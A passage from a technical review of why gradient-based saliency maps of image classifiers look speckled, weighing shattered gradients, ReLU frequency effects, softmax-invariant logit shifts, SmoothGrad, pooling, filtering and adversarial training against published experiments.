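where wik is the weight from pixel i to hidden neuron k, vk is the weight from that neuron to the score, and the switch sk is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Each further layer multiplies the signal by another set of weights and another set of switches. Multiplying everything out gives a sum over paths, each of which runs from the pixel through one neuron per layer to the score:

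∂f/∂xi = Σpaths (product of the weights on the path) · (product of the switches on the path).

A neuron that is off blocks every path through it. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on heatmaps for weather forecasting, uses the same formula to separate the weights, which are fixed after training, from the factors that depend on the input.

In the small network from the previous section, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and f = h1 + 2·h2, switching off one neuron can change the gradient sharply while the score barely changes. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.9, both neurons are on, the score is 4.1, and the derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 3 and −1. Raising x2 to 2.1 turns h2 off. The score dips to 4 and returns to 4.1, but the derivative for x1 falls from 3 to 1 and the derivative for x2 changes from −1 to 1.

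Both sets of derivatives are correct. At x2 = 1.9, the value of −1 correctly predicts the effect of raising x2 by up to 0.1, but not by more. The first two hypotheses are hard to separate because a gradient map is always accurate for changes too small to flip a switch. The dispute is about whether the sensitivities are still informative for larger changes.

### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how similar a network's gradients are at different inputs. They wanted to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, not why heatmaps are noisy. They began with a randomly weighted network with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed its derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

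With one hidden layer, the derivative behaved like a random walk. As the input rises, neurons switch on one at a time, each adding a small random weight to the derivative, so nearby inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, where knowing the value at one input doesn't help predict the value at the next.

The path formula explains why. Suppose that each of L layers has N neurons, that half of them are on for each of two inputs, and that a quarter are on for both. Then (N/2)^L paths are open for either input, but only (N/4)^L are open for both. The weights of different paths are uncorrelated in a random network, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. Their correlation is therefore

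(N/4)^L / (N/2)^L = 1/2^L,

which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and about one in a million for 20.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which creates a path around the layer's switches that any two inputs share. With skip connections alone, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls to (3/4)^L after L layers, or about 0.06 for 10 layers. It falls much more slowly if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by a constant β and uses batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a common mean and spread. The correlation is then roughly proportional to 1/(β√L) in deep networks. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. Without skip connections, there is no detectable correlation after 100 layers.

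In networks without skip connections or batch normalization, most neurons in the deepest layers were on for every input or off for every input, which made them effectively linear. Adding batch normalization resulted in most neurons being on for about half the inputs. The formula's assumption that a quarter of neurons are on for both inputs therefore holds on average only with batch normalization.

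The researchers also tested convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They computed the gradient for each of 256 images and measured how closely the set of gradients resembled white noise. The resemblance grew much faster with depth in the networks without skip connections.

All these results concern networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training. The theorem does not establish that shattering causes noise in trained networks, though later work often cites it as a cause and may be right. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) cites it as one, as did Kohlbrenner and colleagues for VGG-16.

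### From neighbouring inputs to neighbouring pixels

Besides the difference in training, shattering and speckle involve different comparisons. Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs, such as points on a line or separate photographs. Speckle consists of differences between pixels within the gradient map of a single image, and for that image each ReLU is fixed as on or off.

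Smilkov and colleagues examined a trained network, but they too compared different inputs. They tracked the red, green and blue derivatives at one pixel of a photograph while gradually adding faint random noise to the whole image. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly. The derivatives nevertheless changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. The switching hypothesis predicts such changes, although Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation a conjecture.

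*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* reports that perturbing the input of a convolutional network displaces the patterns in its heatmap. If a pattern moves by a pixel or two, the derivative at a fixed pixel can change a lot while the map as a whole stays much the same. A plot of that one pixel cannot show what happened to the rest of the map.

In convolutional networks, the two comparisons are linked. Suppose a network applies the same function φ to every patch of the image, with patches spaced one pixel apart, and averages the results to get the score. The derivative at a pixel then adds up derivatives of φ from all the patches that contain that pixel. Moving to the next pixel replaces each patch in this sum with the one beside it. Away from the image's edges, neighbouring pixels can therefore have different derivatives only if φ has different gradients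 at patches one pixel apart.

In clear sky, such patches are nearly identical. If the gradient of φ varied slowly, the map would be almost uniform there, whereas a shattered gradient could turn faint differences between patches into speckle. But the figure of 1/2^L is too low for patches this similar. If they shared 95 per cent of their active neurons in each layer, instead of half, the same counting argument would give a correlation of 0.95^L, which is 0.44 for 16 layers. Many real networks also pool neighbouring values or move their filters several pixels at a time, which can leave other patterns in the map.

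### The spectral account

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the variation between pixels directly. Any heatmap is a sum of waves. A gradual change across the whole image is a wave of low frequency, while values that alternate from pixel to pixel have a high frequency. The power spectrum S(ω) shows how much of the map each frequency ω accounts for, and the **expected frequency** is the average

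EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω.

A speckled map has a high expected frequency. Before computing this frequency, the researchers replaced each pixel's value with its rank in the map so that a few very large derivatives could not dominate the result.

Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the speckle using a second kind of frequency, which describes how abruptly the score changes as the pixel values change. The bend in the ReLU gives the network sharp transitions, and therefore high frequencies of this kind. They argue that these reappear as high spatial frequencies in the gradient map when neighbouring pixels have similar values, as they do in photographs.

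Their proof uses kernel theory, which approximates a trained network by a sum of bumps centred on the training images. The proof then simplifies this sum to a single bump. For a ReLU network, the bump has a sharp peak, like exp(−|d|), where d is the difference between the image and the training image. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have brightness 0.50 in the training image, but 0.49 and 0.51 in the image being explained. The slope of the bump is about +0.99 for the first pixel and −0.99 for the second. A rounded bump, exp(−d²), has slopes of only +0.02 and −0.02.

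This calculation is weak because it applies the bump to each pixel separately. If d is instead the ordinary distance between two whole images, the slope at a pixel is proportional to the difference between the images at that pixel. The slope then passes smoothly through zero between the two pixels, and the jump disappears. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the account, and the experiments matter more.

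In those experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)), where β now sets how sharply the function bends. The larger β is, the closer the function is to a ReLU. They trained convolutional networks of three to five layers, without skip connections or batch normalization, on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, and two sizes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They repeated each experiment with ten different sets of starting weights.

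On average, the expected frequency of the gradient map rose with β on all four. For one Imagenette network, it was 0.202 with β = 0.9 and 0.390 with the ReLU, in the paper's units. This confirms that the ReLU's sharp bend contributes to the variation between pixels, at least in small networks.

It does not settle whether the variation is useful to the network. To compare networks of similar ability, the researchers stopped training at a fixed accuracy, 60 per cent for Imagenette. When they let training continue, the smoother networks reached lower accuracy than the ReLU networks. The researchers attribute this to the loss of high-frequency information, which would support the hypothesis that the network uses scattered details. But they also note that ReLU networks start from better-tested initial weights and generally train more easily, so the difference may come from training.

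The results on architecture fit shattering poorly. If shattering caused the speckle, deeper networks should give noisier maps and skip connections should make them less noisy. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect and that skip connections slightly increased the high frequencies. Batch normalization increased them a lot, which does fit, since it makes neurons switch more often. They acknowledge the conflict over skip connections and leave it open. It may arise because the two groups measured different things:

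| Work | Gradients compared | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Balduzzi and colleagues, one-number network | At neighbouring inputs | Random |
| Balduzzi and colleagues, theorem and CIFAR-10 | At separate inputs | Random |
| Smilkov and colleagues | One pixel's derivatives in nearly identical images | Trained |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues | Across the pixels of one map | Trained |

One prediction of the spectral account also failed in a vision transformer, a newer type of image classifier. ReLU gave a slightly lower expected frequency (0.239) than GELU, a smooth activation function (0.248). The researchers suggest that their kernel approximation may not suit transformers.

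### The explanation gap

Many methods in effect replace the network f with a smoother function f̃, called a surrogate, and show the gradient of f̃ instead. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the **explanation gap** as the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over the data:

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx.

They present this gap as a measure of faithfulness, where a large gap means an unfaithful map. A plain gradient map uses no surrogate, so its gap is always zero. The measure therefore cannot show that gradient maps are more faithful than decompositions. In the two-pixel model from the first section, the correct division of the score would count as unfaithful only because it differs from the gradient.

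The surrogate is usually implicit, so the researchers used the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the gradient map to estimate the gap. This estimate is crude because a map and its mirror image have the same expected frequency, so the estimated gap between them is zero even if one highlights the object and the other highlights empty sky.

The expected frequencies themselves are more informative. For the Imagenette network with the ReLU, they were:

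| Method | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.390 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 |
| LRP | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad (averages the maps of noisy copies) | 0.286 |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were designed to handle saturation, yet their maps were no smoother than the gradient map. This suggests that saturation does not cause the speckle, unless multiplying by the pixel values added as much roughness as the methods removed. Saturation could still explain why the background stands out. Heatmap colours are usually scaled to the largest value in the map, so if saturation makes the derivatives on the object small, those in the background look large.

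The value for LRP is about what would be expected from the basic or epsilon rule, since both follow the gradient. A rule that favours positive contributions could give a quite different value.

### A function added to every logit

The remaining hypothesis concerns the choice of score. With logits f1, …, fC for the C classes, the softmax gives class i the probability

pi = exp(fi) / Σj exp(fj).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fi to ∇fi + ∇g. Since g can be any differentiable function, two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every image can have completely different logit gradient maps.

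In the two-pixel model, the logit for "car" was x1 + 3·x2, with x1 = 2 on the object and x2 = 0.1 in the background. Suppose that the only other class is "truck", with the logit 3·x2. Changing x2 shifts both logits equally, so the probability of "car" depends only on x1 and is 0.88 for any value of x2. Yet x2 still accounts for 90 per cent of the squared gradient of the car logit. Subtracting 3·x2 from both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the car logit's gradient at x2 to zero.

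A correctly computed map can therefore mark a background that has no influence on the decision. Whether this happens in practice depends on what the shared part of a trained network's logits encodes. Standard training does not directly constrain that part, because it penalizes only wrong probabilities.

#### What the shared part may contain

Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that gradient maps of ordinary networks have any recognizable structure, since they could look like anything. They propose that the logits also act as a model of the images. If we interpret exp(fi(x)) as a measure of how probable image x is among images of class i, the gradient of the logit shows which changes would make the image more typical of class i. These changes need not separate class i from other classes. For example, making the sky look more natural might raise the logits of many classes at once.

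They tested this on an 18-layer network with skip connections, trained on small photographs in 100 classes. One version was trained with a penalty called score matching, which pulls the logit's gradient towards the gradient of the true image distribution. Another was trained with a penalty meant to do the opposite. The first version gave cleaner gradient maps than ordinary training, and the second gave the noisiest maps of the three.

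They also generated images by starting from random inputs and following the gradient to increase a class's logit. A separately trained classifier recognized the intended class in 73 per cent of images from the model trained with score matching, 59 per cent from the ordinarily trained model and 16 per cent from the model trained with the opposing penalty.

These results fit the proposal, but a fourth version with a penalty only on the size of the gradient reached 80 per cent. The cleaner maps may therefore come from smaller gradients rather than from a better model of the images. Either way, the training objective matters as well as the architecture. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) likewise reports that ordinary training gives noisy maps and adversarial training gives sparse ones.

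In another experiment, they replaced the pixels that a map ranked as least relevant with the image's average value, then measured the ordinary network's accuracy. Maps from the score-matched network identified dispensable pixels better than the ordinary network's own maps did. The ordinary network's speckled gradient was thus a poor guide to how the network behaved under large changes, although it was exact for tiny ones.

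#### Using probabilities instead

Adding g to every logit does not change the probabilities, so one could instead differentiate the probability, or the training loss computed from it. The first section covers Simonyan and colleagues' objection to this, and Srinivas and Fleuret give two more. When the network is very confident, the loss gradient is close to zero, so small random effects can dominate the map. The loss can also contain rapid oscillations that barely affect its value but have large derivatives. For example, 0.01·sin(1000·x1) never exceeds 0.01 in size, but its derivative can reach 10.

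#### The effect on decompositions

Decompositions of a logit have the same problem. Their shares add up to fi before the change and to fi + g afterwards, so at least one share must change unless g is zero at the image. When the method uses a baseline, the total stays the same only if g has the same value at the image and the baseline. The epsilon rule and DeepLIFT modify the derivatives, but they still start from a logit that includes g.

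In the car example, the background pixel receives 13 per cent of the car logit. Adding 10·x2 to both logits raises the car logit to 3.3 and the background's share to 1.3, or 39 per cent. Subtracting 3·x2 from both instead lowers the background's share to zero. The probability of "car" is 0.88 in all three cases. Conservation doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that the shares add up to the chosen score.

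Integrated gradients is less sensitive to ripples than a gradient map. If g is the sine function above, the method attributes to x1 the difference in g between the baseline and the image, which is at most 0.02, while a gradient map could change by 10.

One remedy for both kinds of map is to explain the difference between two logits, because g cancels. For "car" minus "truck", the gradient is zero at x2, and gradient × input assigns the whole difference of 2 to x1. The map shows why the "car" logit is higher than the "truck" logit, and comparing "car" with another class could produce a different map.

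The same problem affects tests that judge a heatmap by altering pixels and measuring the fall in the logit, because part of the fall may come from g. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

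## Experiments that remove the noise by changing the map or the network

If one of the proposed causes produces the noise, removing it should give a cleaner map. Researchers have tried this by averaging gradients, swapping parts of the network, filtering the map and changing how the network is trained. A cleaner map supports the proposed cause, but it does not show that the new map is more faithful. Blurring removes speckle from any map, even when the speckle correctly shows what the network reacts to. The next section covers Rectified Gradient, a repair aimed at irrelevant features.

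### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues reasoned that if derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances, their average over many similar images should mean more than their value at one image. Their method, **SmoothGrad**, has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score for each copy.
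3. Average the n gradients pixel by pixel.

As a formula, with εk for the noise in copy k, the map is

(1/n) · Σk ∇f(x + εk).

For Inception V3, the recommended σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values, although the best level varied between images. More copies gave smoother maps, with little visible change beyond 50.

In a random sample of 200 photographs, SmoothGrad's maps looked consistently more coherent than gradient maps or integrated gradients. The improvement was largest for objects on a uniform background. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values on the backward pass, gave sharper maps but often failed on those images. In photographs of two objects, SmoothGrad also seemed to separate the classes better than the other methods. All these judgements were made by eye, so they concern how plausible the maps look.

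*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) applied SmoothGrad, with 100 noisy copies of each image, to two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and reported that no noise level seemed to produce a sharp map.

### The gradient of a smoothed model

Define a new model whose score is the average of the original score over all possible noisy copies of the image:

fσ(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

Differentiating an average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives, so

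∇fσ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)].

SmoothGrad approximates the right-hand side with n copies, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) defines the method's expected map this way. SmoothGrad's map is therefore the gradient map of the smoothed model fσ, up to sampling error. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that it becomes the ordinary gradient map as σ shrinks to zero.

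In the small network from the previous section, f = ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2), the derivative for x1 dropped from 3 to 1 as x2 rose from 1.9 to 2.1 and switched off the second neuron. With noise of σ = 0.5, that neuron is on in 56 per cent of the noisy copies at x2 = 1.9 and in 44 per cent at x2 = 2.1. The averaged derivative for x1 is therefore 2.11 at the first point and 1.89 at the second, so the jump almost disappears. But the original network's derivative for x1 is not 2.11 anywhere nearby.

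The identity holds only if the average keeps the signs. In the same network, the derivative for x2 is −1 when the second neuron is on and +1 when it is off. At x2 = 1.9 the signed average is −0.11, which is the smoothed model's derivative. The average of the absolute values is 1, since both derivatives have size 1. Taking the absolute value after averaging, to colour the map, is fine. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values but describe it as the gradient of a noise-smoothed model, which is true only of the signed average.

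### Whose behaviour the averaged map explains

SmoothGrad explains the original network only as far as the network treats the noisy copies like the original image. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues found that the recommended noise is large enough to move images across the decision boundary (the border between two predicted classes) and significantly lowers accuracy. Some of the averaged gradients therefore come from images that the network would label differently. Mehrpanah and colleagues would count the difference between the gradients of the original network and its smoothed version as an explanation gap.

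This also weakens SmoothGrad as a test of the switching hypothesis. Bykov and colleagues suggest that the noise helps partly by moving the image to places near the boundary where the score is steep, in which case SmoothGrad would be correcting for saturation. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that noise might sharpen the maps because it affects some textures more than others. Even if the speckle accurately showed what the network reacts to, averaging over noisy copies could still remove it.

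In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen examined whether smoothing can mislead. They compared SmoothGrad maps for an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer photograph classifier, with plain gradient maps for a second ResNet-50 trained to withstand misleading pixel changes. As the number of noisy copies used by SmoothGrad increased from 0 to 800, the two networks' maps became up to 1.4 times as similar on average. A user could conclude that two different networks work the same way. However, two smooth maps of the same photograph might resemble each other just because both are smooth, so the result does not show that SmoothGrad displays the second network's reasons.

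Bykov and colleagues proposed adding noise to the weights instead of the image. Their method, NoiseGrad, averages the maps of many slightly altered networks, and FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto photographs, assigning the backgrounds evenly across the digit classes so that they would give no clue to the answer. The results for 256 test images were:

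| Method | Location of the digit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.73 | 0.341 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.347 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.364 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.370 |

The faithfulness column measures how well the values of random groups of pixels predict how much the output falls when the researchers remove those pixels. SmoothGrad located the digit much better than the gradient map, but its faithfulness score was almost the same. The scores of individual images varied by about 0.15 around each average, far more than the averages differed between methods.

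### Squares and variances

Two variants of SmoothGrad keep the fluctuations that the signed average cancels. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the derivatives, and VarGrad takes their variance across the noisy copies. According to the formula in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018), the two are related by

average of squares = (signed average)² + variance.

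For x2 in the small network, this reads 1 = 0.01 + 0.99. Nearly all of the squared version consists of fluctuation.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) cites an analysis showing that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every noisy copy of the image, so VarGrad gives every pixel zero, including pixels that determine the score. It therefore doesn't measure sensitivity or contribution.

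Even so, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that both variants identified informative pixels far better than ordinary SmoothGrad. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in three photograph collections with an average colour, trained new networks on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing the pixels chosen by ordinary SmoothGrad lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels, and often less than removing those chosen by a single gradient map. They averaged maps from only 15 noisy copies of each image, so more copies might have helped.

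Part of the difference comes from the sign, since squaring makes pixels with large negative derivatives count as important. Squaring a single gradient map improved the results slightly, but most of the gain appeared only when Hooker and colleagues combined squaring with averaging over noisy copies. They also noted that for many images the averaged gradient was much smaller than its fluctuations. If the fluctuations were meaningless, a map of their magnitude should not find informative pixels so well. Pixels where the derivative changes a lot may be where the network detects edges or other details.

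The choice of variant also matters. According to Hooker and colleagues, the open-source SmoothGrad code squared the derivatives by default, so its default map was not the gradient of the smoothed model.

### Max-pooling and striding

Many image networks shrink their internal maps in several stages. One method is **max-pooling**, which divides a map into small blocks, often two by two, and passes on only the largest value in each. On the backward pass, the position with the largest value receives the block's entire derivative, and the others receive zero. If every two-by-two block has a derivative of 1, each block gets one 1 and three 0s, and the map looks like a checkerboard or scattered dots. Average-pooling would give all four positions the same value, 0.25.

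Striding, which moves a filter several positions at a time, can have a similar effect. Suppose a filter covers three adjacent positions and moves two at a time. Every second position then belongs to two filter placements, and the positions between them belong to only one. If the weights are all equal, and so are the derivatives from the layer above, the gradient at every second position is twice as large as at its neighbors.

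In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the gradient consisted of high spatial frequencies at different depths of a version of ResNet-50. The share jumped at each max-pooling step and stayed roughly stable between these steps. An untrained network gave almost the same profile, so training cannot be the source of the jumps.

When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, the high frequencies decreased markedly. The same change also reduced them in VGG-16. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 reduced them too, while strides of 2 and 4 gave similar results. Some high-frequency patterns remained even with average-pooling, and they thought these might come from striding.

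This is good evidence that pooling causes part of the speckle, since Muzellec and colleagues changed the suspected component and observed the effect. But it does not show that the speckle is false. A tiny change to a value that is not the largest in its block has no effect on the output of max-pooling, so the zeros in the gradient are correct. Switching to average-pooling produces a different network with different sensitivities. They did not report faithfulness scores for the networks with average-pooling, so the experiment does not show whether the cleaner maps are better explanations.

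### Filtering out high frequencies

Muzellec and colleagues also left the network unchanged and filtered its gradient. Their method, FORGrad, removes frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient. For each combination of network and heatmap method, they tried many cut-offs on 1,280 photographs and kept the one with the best faithfulness score. They then tested it on 1,280 other photographs.

The faithfulness score is the result of an insertion test minus the result of a deletion test. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in the order of the heatmap and records the predicted probability, which should fall quickly. The insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. The table gives the scores before and after filtering.

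| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 → 0.35 | −0.09 → 0.01 | 0.16 → 0.15 |
| RISE, unfiltered | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

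RISE covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, without using gradients. This took 626 seconds for 100 images on ResNet-50, compared with less than a second for a gradient map.

Filtering helped most on ResNet-50, where it raised the gradient map's score above those of both unfiltered decompositions. In this test, removing high frequencies improved the score more than switching from sensitivities to contributions. As the pooling account predicts, the effect was smaller on the vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. The score of integrated gradients fell on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, although Muzellec and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent.

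The higher scores may partly result from how the test works. In a second version, which replaced missing pixels with random noise, the researchers reported insertion and deletion separately for ResNet-50. Filtering the gradient map raised its insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but it also raised the deletion score from 0.08 to 0.09, which is slightly worse because lower is better for deletion. The filtered map was therefore no better at finding pixels whose removal harms the prediction. It may do well at insertion because inserting neighbouring pixels reveals a recognizable piece of the object, while inserting the same number of scattered pixels does not.

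Muzellec and colleagues tested random maps to check whether the score favours smooth ones. Smooth blobs in random places scored −0.018 and scattered dots scored 0.041, so smoothness alone does not raise the score. But a randomly placed blob often misses the object, so the check does not rule out that smoothing raises the score of a map that already points roughly to the right place.

They also argued that the high frequencies are uninformative because the filtered gradient predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the full gradient. This result depends on which changes are tested. If a change raises all the pixels in a region equally, the positive and negative speckles cancel, so the full gradient has little advantage. A change that follows the speckle, raising some pixels and lowering their neighbours, can have a much larger effect.

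### Adversarial training

Such speckled changes are the basis of adversarial examples, images altered by tiny, deliberately chosen amounts so that a network misclassifies them. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, and the score is close to linear over that range. The largest possible change in the score is then

ε · Σi |∂f/∂xi|,

which the attacker achieves by moving every pixel in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. Each pixel may have a small effect, but there are many of them. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If their derivatives have an average size of 0.01, changing each value by 1/255 can shift the score by 5.9.

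**Adversarial training** generates altered images of this kind throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. To resist the attack, the network has to reduce the sum above, which includes the many small derivatives in the background. This pushes the network to concentrate its sensitivity on fewer pixels.

Bansal and colleagues found that adversarially trained versions of two photograph classifiers had plain gradient maps with visible structure, such as the outline of a goblet, without any averaging or filtering. These maps also changed much less than the ordinary networks' maps when the researchers added random noise to the image. The same method produced speckled maps for the ordinary networks, so the difference must come from the networks.

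In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) show how much the small derivatives can matter. Their ordinary network for Imagenette classified 96.3 per cent of the test images correctly, but only 1.6 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 1/255. The attack repeatedly follows the signs of the gradient of the training loss, so it exploits the same kind of scattered sensitivity that a gradient map displays.

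This supports the view that the noise reflects real sensitivity. Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, which fits the prediction that a network unable to react to scattered pixels should classify less well. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy was 75.59 per cent with ordinary training and 56.25 per cent with adversarial training, though the harder training task could explain part of that loss.

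Real sensitivity is still not contribution, so a successful attack does not show that the sky helped to produce the original label.

### Smoothing inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a smoothing step inside the network. After the first block of layers, they blur each feature map (the grid of values that one filter produces), mix the blurred maps and add the result to the original maps. They motivated this with a bound for a model with one layer, f(x) = H(w·x):

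‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖.

The gradient thus changes slowly if the activation function H curves gently and the weights w are small. The bound does not cover the ReLU, which has no second derivative at zero, and it does not apply directly to deep networks. The case for the smoothing step therefore depends on the experiments.

They trained three networks on each of three image collections and averaged the map measures over 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. The table gives the results for plain gradient maps.

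| Images and training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Sparsity | Instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3 | 66.8 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
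| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 54.3 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8 | 53.9 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 96.3 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial | 70.8 | 12.2 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| Imagenette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6 | 13.5 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Sparsity is measured by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if all but one are zero. Sparsity rose sharply on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where adversarial training made the networks much more resistant to attack, and only slightly on Imagenette, where it did not. This supports the link between sensitivity and speckle, although the three datasets also differed in network and attack strength.

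Instability is the largest ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the logits, among slightly altered images with the same predicted class. Adversarial training raised it and smoothing lowered it again, but the ordinary networks still had the lowest values. The measure may overstate the instability of adversarially trained networks, because their logits change less and the same change in the map therefore gives a higher ratio. When Bhusal and colleagues instead added random noise to the images and compared the maps directly, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and smoothing improved them further.

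To measure faithfulness, they removed the highest-ranked pixels, filled the gaps using neighbouring pixels and recorded how far performance fell. Adversarial training barely changed this score on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette, even though it made the maps sparser. Smoothing clearly raised it only on Imagenette. Comparisons between networks are also uncertain, because some networks may cope better with missing pixels than others. Comparing maps from the same network avoids this problem. On the ordinary networks, integrated gradients scored 0.32, 0.42 and 0.33 on the three datasets, well above the gradient maps' 0.22, 0.20 and 0.13.

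### Ratings by 65 students

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. Each student rated one map from each of the three networks for 20 images, ten from Fashion-MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. The order was random, and the students did not know which network had produced each map. They rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that it made them trust the classification.

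| Training | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The last column comes from a separate task in which the students saw the three maps side by side. They often commented that the ordinary maps were too noisy and that the smoothed ones matched the object better.

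In the ratings, people with relevant training preferred the cleaner maps and found them more convincing, which matters if a noisy map would lead users to ignore an explanation. Smoothing added only 0.06 points of trust beyond adversarial training, and even the highest average was close to the middle of the scale.

But the students had no independent way to know which pixels a network had used, so their ratings cannot measure faithfulness. They also trusted the ordinary networks least, although these were about ten percentage points more accurate on ordinary images from both collections. A study could test whether the maps help people judge when to trust a network by asking participants to predict when each network will be wrong.

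## Experiments with pixels known to carry no information

In an ordinary photograph, nobody knows in advance which pixels a classifier should ignore. Sky may help it recognize an aeroplane, so a heatmap that marks the sky could be right. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by adding pixels they know are useless, training a network on the altered images and checking whether a heatmap marks those pixels.

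Such a test must be interpreted carefully, because a pixel that carries no information about the class can still affect the score. If the network never learned to ignore the pixel, a gradient map that marks it accurately reflects how the network behaves.

### A random patch in the corner

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues covered the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 pixel patch of random values between 0 and 1. A small convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 73.1 per cent when trained on these images and 74.6 per cent when trained on the originals, so the corner had contained little that the network needed.

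The researchers looked only at the patch's inner 8 × 8 pixels, because the first layer's 3 × 3 filters mix patch and photograph at the border. The derivatives there were still consistently nonzero across the test images, so the researchers concluded that gradient maps can be untruthful.

The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that a pixel can have a large derivative without carrying information about the class. The derivatives would be wrong only if tiny changes to the patch left the score the same, and the researchers did not report testing this. When they later used the set-up to compare heatmap methods, every image had the same patch. If the patch never changes during training, the network is not penalized for being sensitive to changes in it. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that detects edges in the photograph will respond to edges in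 the patch.

Kim and colleagues proposed that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. Any feature that passes through the ReLUs connects its pixels to the score, even if it is irrelevant.

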